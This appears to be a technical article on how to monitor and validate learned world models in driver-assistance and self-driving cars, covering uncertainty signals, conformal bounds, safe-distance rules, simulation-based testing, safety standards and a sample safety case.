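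The networks received three successive images but hardly used the block's movement between them. When the researchers replaced the two older images with copies of the newest, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3 percent. None of the networks detected the evidence of a slippery floor, so that evidence could not make their predictions disagree. Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied set of networks to help. The three networks were trained for only about 5 percent as many steps as the published model they copied, but that model also hardly used the movement.

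Disagreement was more useful under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the real error, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.56 one step ahead but fell to 0.22 by 15 steps, and a planner needs the longer predictions.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another type of world model, predictions that started from unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar ones, so disagreement shrank while the predictions moved away from the truth. In a car, a predicted near-crash could turn into ordinary traffic in this way, and the prediction could look more certain as it changed. Khan and Šiljak did not see this drift in their model.

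A monitor can also check directly for unfamiliar input. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, for the driving planner VAD, image novelty was almost useless for predicting failures, while a monitor trained on labelled failures predicted them well. This result depends on how failure is defined. If it means a heading more than 10 degrees off the human driver's, the navigation command alone predicts failures fairly well because such errors are common in turns, so a monitor with a good score may be doing little more than detecting turns.

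Several networks also cost more to train and run than one, as *Mimir* (2025) points out.

### Surprise comes after the fact

The car can also check each prediction against what happens next. At every step, the software compares the state $\hat z_t$ that the world model predicted a moment ago with the state $z_t$ that it infers from the new images:

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$$

Engineers call a large prediction error "surprise." *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy* (Rushby, 2021) argues that this one signal can reveal many kinds of fault, from an inaccurate model to traffic that develops unexpectedly.

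On slippery ground, surprise worked better than disagreement, roughly doubling in Khan and Šiljak's experiment. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) sent a simulated car into a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An ensemble's uncertainty score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, but the prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone. Their own monitor steered the car away in time. It judges safety by the worst state within a certain distance of the prediction, and widens that distance when recent errors have been large.

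The weakness of surprise is that the software can check a prediction only once its moment has come. Suppose the world model predicts that the car ahead will hold its speed, but that car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the alarm threshold is half a metre, the real and predicted positions take

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5}{7}} \approx 0.38 \text{ seconds}$$

to move that far apart. In the earlier example of an obstacle 40 metres ahead at 50 km/h, the driver had only 0.4 seconds to spare. A lower threshold would shorten the delay, but small measurement errors would then set off false alarms.

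Surprise gives no advance warning of a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The predictions match the images until she steps out, and by then an ordinary detector can detect her too. Surprise is more useful for detecting lasting faults. If the car slows less than predicted during gentle braking, the software can infer that the road is slippery before it has to brake hard.

Some failures build up gradually. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reports that, in a robot inspection task, prediction error identified the outcome an average of 1 to 3 seconds before a human observer did. That much warning would greatly help a driver, though sudden hazards are unlikely to allow it.

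The software also has to judge whether a surprising reading comes from a faulty sensor or a real event. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to reject faulty sensor readings, which helped simulated cars cope with corrupted images. On a real street, the most surprising reading may be a child running into the road, and rejecting it would discard a hazard the sensors had detected. Rushby suggests comparing different kinds of sensor. If only the camera readings are surprising, the camera is probably at fault, but if the radar readings are surprising too, something has probably changed on the road.

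In *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025) use a sliding window of recent moments to estimate how reliable a traffic predictor is. They tested the method in three simulated scenarios. The window should make the monitor less sensitive to a single odd frame but add some delay.

A fault that affects the prediction and the observation in the same way does not increase the prediction error. Rushby gives the example of a system that cannot detect red cars. The system neither predicts nor observes a red car, so its prediction error stays small until it collides with one.

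### Judging imagined futures

Another kind of monitor estimates how likely the car is to stay safe. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, compared two designs. One goes straight from recent images to a verdict of safe or unsafe. The other uses a world model:

1. An encoder compresses the recent images into latent states.
2. A forecaster predicts the state a set number of frames ahead.
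3. An evaluator judges whether the predicted state is safe.
4. A calibrator turns the evaluator's score into a probability.

They tested both designs on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track and on a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. In their 2025 follow-up, Mao and colleagues added small real cars that had to stay in their lane. The table shows how often two of the follow-up's predictors missed a hazard by classifying an unsafe situation as safe.

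| Test | Frames ahead | Direct verdict (simple image network) | With a forecast (newest network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 60 | 27% | 18% |
| Simulated racing car | 120 | 39% | 27% |
| Simulated racing car | 180 | 54% | 36% |
| Small real cars | 30 | 26% | 32% |
| Small real cars | 60 | 37% | 35% |
| Small real cars | 90 | 43% | 42% |

A 2024 study found that the direct design did better at long range. The follow-up, which used newer networks, concluded the opposite, but on the small real cars the two predictors had identical overall accuracy at the two longer ranges. Even with a forecast, the monitor missed more than a third of the unsafe situations at the longest range in both tests, so it could not serve as the only safeguard.

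The monitor's probability estimates are better than its safe-or-unsafe predictions. With a calibrated monitor, the car stays safe in about 80 percent of the cases given an 80 percent chance of safety. For the direct network's predictions 180 frames ahead on the racing car, calibration cut the average gap between predicted and actual probability from 14 percentage points to 0.9.

Mao and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee. They group similar predictions, draw many samples from each group, and measure the gap between the average predicted probability of safety and the share of cases that were actually safe. They then compute a bound meant to hold for 95 percent of these gaps. In the follow-up, the bound averaged 9.2 percentage points for the racing car, 4.1 for the cart and 6.3 for the small real cars.

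The guarantee applies to averages over groups of moments, not to single manoeuvres. If the monitor gives a 95 percent chance of safety with a bound of 9 points, at least 86 percent of such moments should be safe, but the driver cannot tell whether the current moment is one of them. Perhaps one prediction window in 100,000 on the road leads to a collision, so a bound of 9 points is too wide to distinguish an ordinary moment from one with a 5 percent risk of a crash.

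The follow-up also reduces the evaluator's errors on distorted predictions. The software makes several altered copies of each predicted image, such as rotated copies or copies with different contrast, and adjusts the evaluator so that its outputs for the copies agree more. On distorted images of the racing car, the share of unsafe scenes classified as safe fell from 53 to 7 percent. This does not help if the predicted image omits the hazard, because the evaluator will then correctly classify the image as showing a safe road.

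*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap by training on failures staged in simulation. It reports that its risk predictor warned of collisions in recorded drives without false alarms, though the predictor had a perfect overhead view of the simulated traffic. The training also keeps harder braking from raising the predicted risk. This prevents the confusion described earlier, in which a model treats braking as a sign of danger, but it could hide the real risk of braking hard in front of a lorry.

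### A bound from ranked errors

Mao and colleagues' guarantee relies on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. The method works with any network.

Suppose engineers have recorded $n$ encounters and measured how far the prediction was off in each. A new encounter will add one more error. If all $n+1$ errors come from the same conditions and their order carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking from smallest to largest. The chance that it does not exceed the $k$-th smallest of the old errors is therefore at least

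$$\frac{k}{n+1}$$

To limit the risk of a larger error to $\alpha$, engineers choose

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 199 errors and a risk of 5 percent, $k = 200 \times 0.95 = 190$. If the 190th smallest error in predicting a pedestrian's position is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.2 metres away from the predicted position. (The rule printed in Mao and colleagues' 2024 article would select only the 96th smallest of 199 errors. The follow-up prints the standard rule, which may partly explain why its average bound for the racing car is 9.2 points instead of 2.2.)

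A planner needs the bound to hold at every step of the imagined future. The simplest way to cover 30 steps together is a union bound, which divides the permitted risk equally among them. Each step then gets $0.05/30$, or one in 600. Since $k$ cannot exceed $n$,

$$(n+1)\left(1-\frac{1}{600}\right) \le n \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 599$$

With exactly 599 recorded encounters, the bound at each step is the largest error measured at that step. If that error is four metres, the planner will treat a car in the next lane as possibly being in the ego vehicle's lane, which is a false hazard. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gets tighter bounds by giving each recorded trajectory a single score that covers all its steps. This leaves only one set of scores to rank, so 199 trajectories would be enough to set the bound from the 190th-smallest score.

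A 5 percent risk is far too high for encounters with pedestrians. To reduce the risk to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 recorded encounters, even for a single step.

The 5 percent is also an average. If a sixth of encounters happen at junctions and the rest on motorways, the error could exceed the bound in 25 percent of junction encounters and 1 percent of motorway encounters, and the overall rate would still be 5 percent. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) therefore calculates separate bounds for different driving scenarios. In one of its examples, the predicted path still goes straight after seven seconds, while the real car has turned left. A single region around the straight path would have to be very large to include the turn.

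### When road conditions change

The ranking argument fails if the new encounter comes from different conditions. Engineers may have collected the errors on dry roads, and then it snows. Say the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors become steadily rarer, and snow doubles them all. The bound that 5 percent of errors exceeded on dry roads is now exceeded by

$$0.05^{1/2} \approx 22\%$$

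and the monitor does not signal that its guarantee has lapsed. When conditions do match, the method works well. On highway recordings, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that calibration brought the share of covered positions close to the 95 percent target.

Engineers can extend the guarantee if they know how much conditions may change. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes two cases. If snow can increase an error by at most half a metre, adding half a metre to the bound is enough. If up to 3 percent of encounters may change in any way, engineers need roughly the 98th percentile of the old errors instead of the 95th. Once that share reaches the permitted risk of 5 percent, no finite bound can provide the guarantee. In both cases engineers need a limit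 on the change, and nobody knows that limit for a road situation that engineers have not yet imagined.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes that prediction errors may differ from those in the calibration data when a car drives with a new policy. A software update that changes the planner could therefore invalidate the bound, even on the same roads in the same weather.

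Cao and Bansal's monitor adjusts its error bound during the drive, widening it after an error exceeds it and narrowing it otherwise. The monitor doesn't require conditions to stay fixed, but its guarantee is weak. With their settings for a simulated robot arm, the guarantee holds with at least 95 percent probability, yet it allows errors above the bound in up to 47 percent of the first 100 steps. Those steps could include all the dangerous ones. Cao and Bansal describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees, although it prevented many failures in their tests.

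### A safe distance from simple physics

A rule-based envelope limits what the learned planner may do, whatever the world model predicts. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, proposed in 2017. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes it as a set of formal constraints on planned motion. For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

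$$d_{\min} = v\,t_r + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,t_r^2 + \frac{(v + a\,t_r)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms give the distance the ego vehicle covers if it starts at speed $v$, keeps accelerating at $a$ during the response time $t_r$, and then brakes at $b$. The last term is the stopping distance of the car in front, which travels at $v_f$ and brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$.

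Take two cars at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), with a response time of half a second, $a = 2$, $b = 5$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared:

$$d_{\min} = 13.9 + 0.25 + 82.8 - 48.2 \approx 49 \text{ metres}$$

If the gap shrinks below 49 metres, the monitor makes the car brake, even if the world model predicts that the car ahead will speed up.

The calculation uses no learned prediction, but it needs correct input. If the sensors report that the car ahead is doing 100 km/h when it is doing 80, the gap actually required is 66 metres, which is more than the monitor calculates. If the car is standing still, the required gap is 97 metres. If the sensors miss the car entirely, the monitor has no gap to check. Rushby stresses that such a checker depends completely on the picture of the surroundings it receives. That picture may exaggerate danger, but any manoeuvre that looks safe in it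 must be safe in reality.

The envelope also depends on assumptions about other road users and the ego vehicle. A car that crashes into a stationary lorry decelerates much harder than the assumed 8 metres per second squared. If worn tyres reduce the ego vehicle's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the required gap rises from 49 to 69 metres.

An independent monitor can greatly reduce missed hazards. If the planner misses one hazard in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100, both miss the same hazard once in 100,000 cases, provided their errors are independent. But if a tenth of the planner's misses happen in glare that also blinds the monitor, both fail about once in 9,200 cases, roughly 11 times as often. A second set of sensors, such as radar, may help more here than a more elaborate rule.

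Automatic emergency braking is a simpler independent safeguard. It usually waits until a crash is imminent, which keeps false alarms rare but often leaves too little room to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking fully 10 metres before an obstacle still hits it at 26 km/h.

### How much time is left for the driver

| Check | Hazards it tends to miss | Likely causes of false alarms | Earliest useful warning |
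|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between networks | Dangers that all the networks leave out | Unfamiliar light or scenery | Before the manoeuvre |
| Surprise | Hidden dangers, and faults shared by prediction and observation | Sensor noise and harmless changes | After events depart from the prediction |
| Safety judged from imagined futures | Dangers absent from the forecast | Distorted predictions | As far ahead as the forecast is reliable |
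| Conformal bound | Dangers in conditions unlike the calibration data | Bounds so wide that they block free lanes | As far ahead as the bound stays narrow |
| Safe-distance rule | Undetected objects and unexpected behaviour | Close but normal traffic | When the gap reaches the limit |

An envelope designed for automatic braking leaves a human very little time to react. At 100 km/h, the rule above triggers 97 metres before a stationary queue. If the car only warns the driver, someone who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops about 20 centimetres short of the queue. Someone who takes 2.72 seconds, the average in the research cited earlier, hits it. When the car is following a moving vehicle, engineers could set $t_r$ to 1.5 seconds so that the driver can respond instead of the software, but that raises the required gap at 100 km/h from 49 to 90 metres, and other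 drivers would constantly move into a gap that long.

### Should rules overrule the learned planner?

Engineers can inspect a short rule far more easily than a network with billions of parameters. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) describe a design with a learned channel, a conventional safe channel and a monitor that switches between them. Established safety methods are enough to assure the monitor and the switch, so the car's safety doesn't depend on the learned part. Rueß and Burton add that this works only for a fairly small class of automated functions. Rules can also produce good driving. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) notes that a rule-based planner is still competitive with learned ones on nuPlan, a driving benchmark.

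The main objection is that fixed rules block safe manoeuvres. Under the rule above, a car joining a motorway at 100 km/h needs 49 metres in front of it and, if the car behind follows the same assumptions, another 49 metres behind, which makes a gap of about 102 metres including its own length. In traffic with one car every two seconds, the gaps are only about 50 metres long, so the car would never merge, although people do so every day. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, object that classical safety fields, which map risk around the car, have fixed shapes that do not adapt to the scene. They train a network to draw the map instead, and report better scores on NAVSIM. A better average on that benchmark does not show that the learned map catches the rare hazards for which engineers add rules.

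*Centaur* (2025) is designed to work without fallback layers by adjusting the planner during the drive to reduce the uncertainty of its decisions. This should help when the planner's uncertainty is high, but it helps less with wrong decisions made with high confidence, because there is little uncertainty to reduce.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes loosening the rules when the learned driver is confident and tightening them when it is not. In preliminary tests with miniature race cars, this method matched the lap times of the loosest fixed filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest in unfamiliar ones. However, it depends on a reliable confidence score. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, a score based on disagreement would have loosened the rules just as the predictions got worse.

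The objection is weaker for Level 2 systems than for driverless cars. If a rule stops a driverless car from merging, the car is stuck, but a Level 2 driver can merge by hand. A strict rule is therefore acceptable if it only makes the car decline a manoeuvre. But a rule that makes the car brake hard in normal traffic may cause a rear-end collision that the driver can't prevent, and the driver may stop using the system.

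## Simulated tests and the safety case

Developers increasingly test driving software inside a world model to help decide whether it is safe enough to release. These tests cover the prediction, the manoeuvre and a simulated outcome. Developers then combine the results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured written argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most of the evidence on these tests comes from work on self-driving cars, and none of the tests includes a supervising driver.

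### A test inside a world model

A recording continues in the same way whatever the tested software decides. In a world model, the software's decisions change what happens next. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes the loop:

1. The test starts with recorded driving from before the critical event, so that the software has time to perceive and respond.
2. The driving software receives images from several cameras and outputs an action or a planned path.
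3. The simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly.
4. The world model generates the next images from the earlier ones and a description of the scene.
5. The software receives those images, and the loop repeats until the test ends.

Developers can use the loop to reproduce a known failure and check whether a new version repeats it. Waymo also uses its simulator for "what if" questions, such as whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

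The simulation loop for a Level 2 system lacks a driver. Developers could add a simulated one, but a driver with a fixed reaction time, such as one who brakes 1.5 seconds after a danger appears, would not reproduce what happened on the Volvo test track, where more than a quarter of the drivers hit an object they were looking at.

### How unsafe software can pass

A simulated test can reveal a crash only if the world model can generate one. Write $p$ for the share of test scenes in which the software would crash on a real road, $h$ for the share of those crashes that appear in the simulation, and $f$ for the share of safe runs in which the simulation shows a crash anyway. The simulated crash rate is then

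$$p_{\text{sim}} = h\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the software would crash in 10 percent of a set of dangerous scenes. Vista, the model that reproduced only 9 of 100 recorded crashes, might then show crashes in 0.9 percent of them. (The real value of $h$ in a test loop may differ, because those 100 predictions followed recorded paths.)

Running more tests does not solve the problem. If 3,000 runs produce no crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the simulated crash rate, but with $h = 0.09$ the real rate could still be 1.1 percent. If $h$ is zero for some type of crash, no number of runs can bound its real rate.

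Even comparisons between two versions can give the wrong answer. Suppose a simulator reproduces 80 percent of rear-end crashes but only 5 percent of pedestrian crashes. A version that would hit the car in front in 2 percent of scenes gets a simulated crash rate of 1.6 percent. A version that would hit a pedestrian in 10 percent of scenes gets a rate of 0.5 percent, so it looks safer.

The risk grows when developers use one network for several jobs. If the car's planner and the simulator share a world model that never predicts a pedestrian stepping into the road, the planner will not anticipate this event and the test will not include it. Software trained inside a simulator may also have learned to exploit its flaws, as the controllers in the Doom experiment did, and doing so raises its score when it is tested in the same simulator. A second simulator, trained separately on different data,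 would expose some of these faults.

Training a simulator on failures makes its success rates more accurate, at least with robots. *ProWorld* (2026) compared simulated and real success rates for 12 combinations of robot software and task. According to the fitted line, a robot that really succeeded 20 percent of the time would score about 34 percent in a simulator trained without failure data and about 27 percent in one trained with it. The correlation between simulated and real success barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.95, so a simulator can correlate highly with real results and still overestimate how often the worst software succeeds.

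Engineers can also put the hazard into the test themselves. In *BirdDreams*, the world model from Nvidia and the South Korean university KAIST, they can add vehicles to a schematic map of the first moment, and the model generates the rest. This guarantees that the hazard is present at the start, but the model generates its later movement, so a car waiting in a side street may never pull out. If engineers instead prescribe the complete movement of every vehicle, the hazard happens as planned, but the other vehicles no longer react to the car under test.

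### Traffic that reacts

Other drivers' reactions matter because the tested software rarely drives exactly as the recorded driver did. If it brakes earlier, a replayed car behind may hit it, although a real driver would have slowed down. The simulator then reports a crash that would not have happened.

BirdDreams is designed to predict those reactions. From a single camera image, it generates two videos of the same scene at once, one from the driver's viewpoint and one from above that shows roads and vehicles as simple coloured shapes. A separate network generates each video, and the two networks exchange information throughout. A car's movement is easier to learn from the overhead view, which has a fixed scale, than from a camera image, where apparent movement depends on distance and one vehicle can hide another. To make the ego vehicle follow a planned path, the software shifts and rotates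 the latest overhead frame as if only the ego vehicle were moving. The networks use the result as a guide and predict how the other vehicles move.

The researchers compared BirdDreams with a similar model that generates only the driver's view. They gave both the same road layout and made the ego vehicle depart from its recorded path. Twenty-five people made 375 comparisons, judging which video showed the surrounding vehicles behaving more realistically. They preferred BirdDreams in 57 percent of cases and the other model in 24 percent, with the rest tied. When they preferred one video, they marked what was wrong with the other.

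| Fault marked in the less realistic video | BirdDreams | Model with the driver's view only |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as vanishing cars | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% |
| No suitable reaction to other vehicles | 11% | 19% |

BirdDreams can also generate crashes. In one example, the same image and planned path led to a collision under one random seed but not under another.

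People can judge from a single video whether a braking car looks natural, but not whether simulated cars brake as often as real ones. A simulator trained on recordings may make other drivers yield too often, as in the roundabout example from the theory section. Software that forces its way in would then pass the simulated tests, even though every video looked plausible. To check, developers could run one scene with hundreds of random seeds and compare the share of drivers who yield with the share in real traffic. The BirdDreams paper shows examples of different outcomes but does not report how often each occurs.

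The model has other limits as a test environment. Its overhead view extends only about 35 metres ahead, which a car at 100 km/h covers in about 1.2 seconds. The ego vehicle was still an average of 3.8 metres from its prescribed position on one dataset and 3.4 metres on another, although part of this may come from the software that reconstructs the path from the video. The comparison covered only vehicles, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians.

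### When a simulated result counts as evidence

Engineers write the physics and sensor models of a classical simulator themselves and check them against measurements, so they can trust it to test unverified software. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that when the simulator is a learned world model, it is unverified too.

The term "action-coverage gap" refers to the weakness, noted earlier, that a world model has little data to support its predictions about actions that human drivers rarely took. Unsafe software is especially likely to choose such actions, so the simulator is least reliable when testing the software that most needs to be rejected.

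Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. Developers must meet the requirements of each level before moving to the next.

| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The videos look realistic and stay coherent |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different videos |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and up to a declared time ahead; the simulator detects and refuses other cases |
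| L3 | Developers can tell whether the simulator or the driving software caused a failure |
| L4 | Within the declared conditions, good results in simulation predict good results on the road |

A simulated result counts as evidence of safety only at L4. The earlier levels draw on existing practice for validating simulators and on standards that require developers to declare where a system can operate. A classical system's operating limits are set by design, but a world model's limits depend on its training data and have to be estimated statistically.

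The researchers tried out the lower levels on two open world models, Vista and Epona. Each model generated 400 videos, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. A separate network then inferred the car's manoeuvre and path from each video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the requested manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
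| Average distance from the requested path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the requested end point | 8% | 28% |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's images looked better, but Epona followed instructions better, so a developer who chose by image quality would have picked the worse test environment. The comparison is imperfect because the two models received their instructions in different formats, and because the network that recovers the paths is off by an average of 0.77 metres on real videos, although the gap between the models is much larger than that error.

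Both models pass L1, which only requires them to match the requested manoeuvre more often than a random guess would, which is one time in eight. Two-thirds of Vista's videos still showed the wrong manoeuvre, and both models were poor at starting and stopping, the manoeuvres that a test of emergency braking needs.

The 1.8-metre limit is generous too. It is half the width of an American lane, so a car within the limit may already be halfway into the next lane. The limit also applies to the average error up to that moment. Since the error grew roughly in a straight line, the final error was probably about twice the average, or around 3.4 metres. Even Epona's 3.2 seconds are too short for a gentle stop from 50 km/h, which takes 4.6 seconds at 3 metres per second squared.

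Neither model reached L2. The researchers measured only how long the models followed instructions, and did not compare the models' reactions with real physics or test whether the models could detect unfamiliar conditions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order, and that L3 requires data on real failures, which are scarce.

Engineers can measure the gap between a generative world model and reality by staging a scene on a test track, running the same scene in the world model, and comparing the results. They can do this for only a limited number of scenes. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap immeasurable because no recording exists of a future that never happened, but that seems too strong.

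### Do simulated and real results agree?

Two of the best-known developers have published claims of realism but few figures. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports Wayve's claims that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving results in early studies and that its rejection rate for synthetic tests had fallen to a fifth. The report gives no correlation, number of tests or list of conditions. Wayve and the University of Warwick are also partners in DriveSafeSim, a project with UK government funding that examines whether such models are valid tools for evaluating safety.

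Waymo argues that its simulator can produce situations its fleet has not encountered because it builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Broad training should help with the circularity, since the videos include things that Waymo's cars have not recorded. However, a network that generates a convincing image of an elephant may still misrepresent how the animal moves or reflects lidar, and Waymo's announcement does not compare simulated results with real ones.

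Researchers at Xiaomi, a Chinese carmaker, tested six versions of their driving software both in a world model and in real vehicles (*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*, 2026). The two rankings of the versions matched for hazardous lane changes and for late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure counts errors and the other rewards avoiding them. If the match was exact, there was a 1 in 720 probability of it occurring by chance for each fault.

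With only six versions, though, the strength of the correlation is very uncertain. Ignoring the sign, the 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 0.24 to 0.99 for lane changes and from 0.09 to 0.98 for late braking. Xiaomi presents these two faults as examples, and the agreement may be weaker for others. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but even the best of the six may be unsafe. Since Xiaomi sells cars with Level 2 assistance, this is probably the closest evidence available for driver assistance, although it covers only the software and not the driver.

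Another check tests whether generated images alone change the software's decisions. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) compared a planner's responses to real images with its responses to simulated versions of the same images. The end points of the four-second plans differed by a median of 15 centimetres, and the decisions to go or stop matched in 99 percent of frames. This is good evidence that the generated images rarely cause failures, but small differences can add up. The planner makes about 19 plans in ten seconds, so if disagreements were independent, at least one would occur in 17 percent of ten-second drives. The check also requires a real image for comparison, and none exists once the simulated car has left the recorded path.

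### Proofs for very small systems

Simulated tests sample individual situations, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a system behaves correctly in every situation within a stated range. For software that drives from camera images, the obstacle is the camera, because no equation gives the image for each position of the car. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, replace the camera with a small network $\hat P$ that turns the physical state into an image. The driving network $C$ turns the image into a brake command, and known equations $f$ give the next state:

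$$\hat s_{t+1} = f\big(\hat s_t,\; C(\hat P(\hat s_t))\big)$$

The world model is deterministic, so the same state always produces the same image. Earlier methods added a random input to vary the images, so a proof has to cover every value of that input. In the experiments, this made the range of possible outcomes 1.9 to 69 times as wide.

One test involved a simulated car approaching a stationary one. It started 6 to 8 metres away, at 6 to 6.4 metres per second (about 22 km/h), with a range of brake strengths. During the next two seconds it had to avoid a collision, and at the end it had to be no more than 3.5 metres from the other car. The verification software works as follows:

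1. It takes a whole block of starting states and calculates limits on all the images they can produce.
2. From these it calculates limits on the possible brake commands, and then on the possible next distances and speeds.
3. It repeats this for 20 steps of a tenth of a second.
4. If even the worst possible distance meets the requirement, every starting state in the block is safe. If even the best one fails, every state is unsafe.
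5. Otherwise the software splits the block and tries again.

After 800 seconds of computing, the method had left 56 percent of the starting range undecided, compared with 61 percent for the next-best method. The roughly 44 percent it had decided includes states proved unsafe, so the share proved safe is smaller.

The systems are tiny. Based on the published layer sizes, the world model has about 31,000 parameters and the driving network about 37,000. The images are greyscale and measure 96 by 96 pixels. comma.ai's simulator has roughly 64,000 times as many parameters as this world model. The method also doesn't have to predict what other road users will do, because the only other car stands still. If the scene included a pedestrian who may or may not step out, a proof would have to cover both possibilities.

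Geng and colleagues state that their certificates hold for the version with the artificial camera, not for the real system. Engineers could close this gap with a margin. If they knew that the real and simulated distances never differed by more than 30 centimetres, a proof that kept a 30-centimetre margin would also hold for the real car. But the experiments measured average differences, and a proof requires the largest one. Geng and colleagues leave that step for future work.

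### What the standards ask for

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, published in November 2026, is the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the standard qualifies a simulator by how well it performs, how it was developed, and how developers use it. For a world model, this would presumably mean comparing its predictions with real drives, documenting the training data and each version, and showing that the tests stay within the conditions for which the comparison holds.

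The standard's title and stated scope refer only to automated driving systems, which excludes Level 2. Makers of driver assistance systems could still apply its method voluntarily. It is also unclear how well the standard suits generative models. A Wayve manager who contributed to the standard told Highways News that he looked forward to it covering "the latest advances in simulation methods".

The June 2022 edition of ISO 21448 applies to Level 2 systems. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise even though no part has failed. A misprediction is a typical example, since the camera, computer and network may all work as designed while the predicted future omits a pedestrian. Under the standard, developers must look for weaknesses in the system and the conditions that trigger them, reduce the resulting risks, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.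 The remaining risk includes risk from situations that nobody has thought of yet, and a simulator that omits the same situations as its training data is little help in finding them. Developers must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the whole vehicle, justify their choice of training and test data, and monitor the component's performance after release. If a world model's training data contains hardly any crashes, the developer should therefore have to identify the gap and explain why the system is safe despite it.

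UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, now in its third edition (2023), is about the safety case itself. Developers choose their own claims and evidence, and the standard does not prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate. They must cover a long list of possible hazards, have the case independently assessed, and track indicators that would show if an assumption proves false on the road. UL wrote the standard for products that operate without human supervision, so a Level 2 developer can use its structure but has to add an argument about the driver.

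### A safety case for one claim

A short fragment for an imaginary Level 2 car shows how the evidence fits together. The claim to support is that the system brakes for a crossing pedestrian despite prediction errors. To make it testable, the developer has to state where it applies and how often it may fail:

*On dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, if a crossing pedestrian is visible from at least 20 metres away, the system stops the car in time in at least 1,999 of 2,000 encounters.*

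The 20 metres are based on the car's stopping distance. The car needs 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h, with a system delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The world model predicts the crossing and the planner stops the car in at least 99% of encounters | 299 staged crossings without a failure | The staged crossings resemble those that customers encounter |
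| 2. When this fails, a separate emergency brake that uses no learned prediction stops the car in at least 95% of cases | 59 track tests with a dummy, without a collision; engineers delete the pedestrian from the imagined futures | A deleted pedestrian is like a real misprediction |
| 3. Once the system detects the danger, the car stops within 18 metres | Brake tests with a full load and worn tyres | The road is dry and the delay is at most 0.3 seconds |
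| 4. The results also hold in streets and light conditions that the track cannot reproduce | Simulated tests, after engineers rerun the track tests in the simulator and get matching results | The match extends to scenes that nobody has staged |

The test numbers are the smallest that support the first two percentages with 95 percent confidence each, if no test fails. The chance that both layers fail is then at most

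$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

or one in 2,000. Since either bound could be wrong, the confidence in the result is only about 90 percent.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption behind the second supporting claim. When engineers delete a pedestrian from the predictions, the cameras and radar still work perfectly. Real mispredictions may occur mostly in low sun or with partly hidden pedestrians, conditions in which the emergency brake also has trouble. If the brake fails in half of these mispredictions, the overall failure rate is one in 200, ten times the permitted rate, even though all 59 track tests succeeded.

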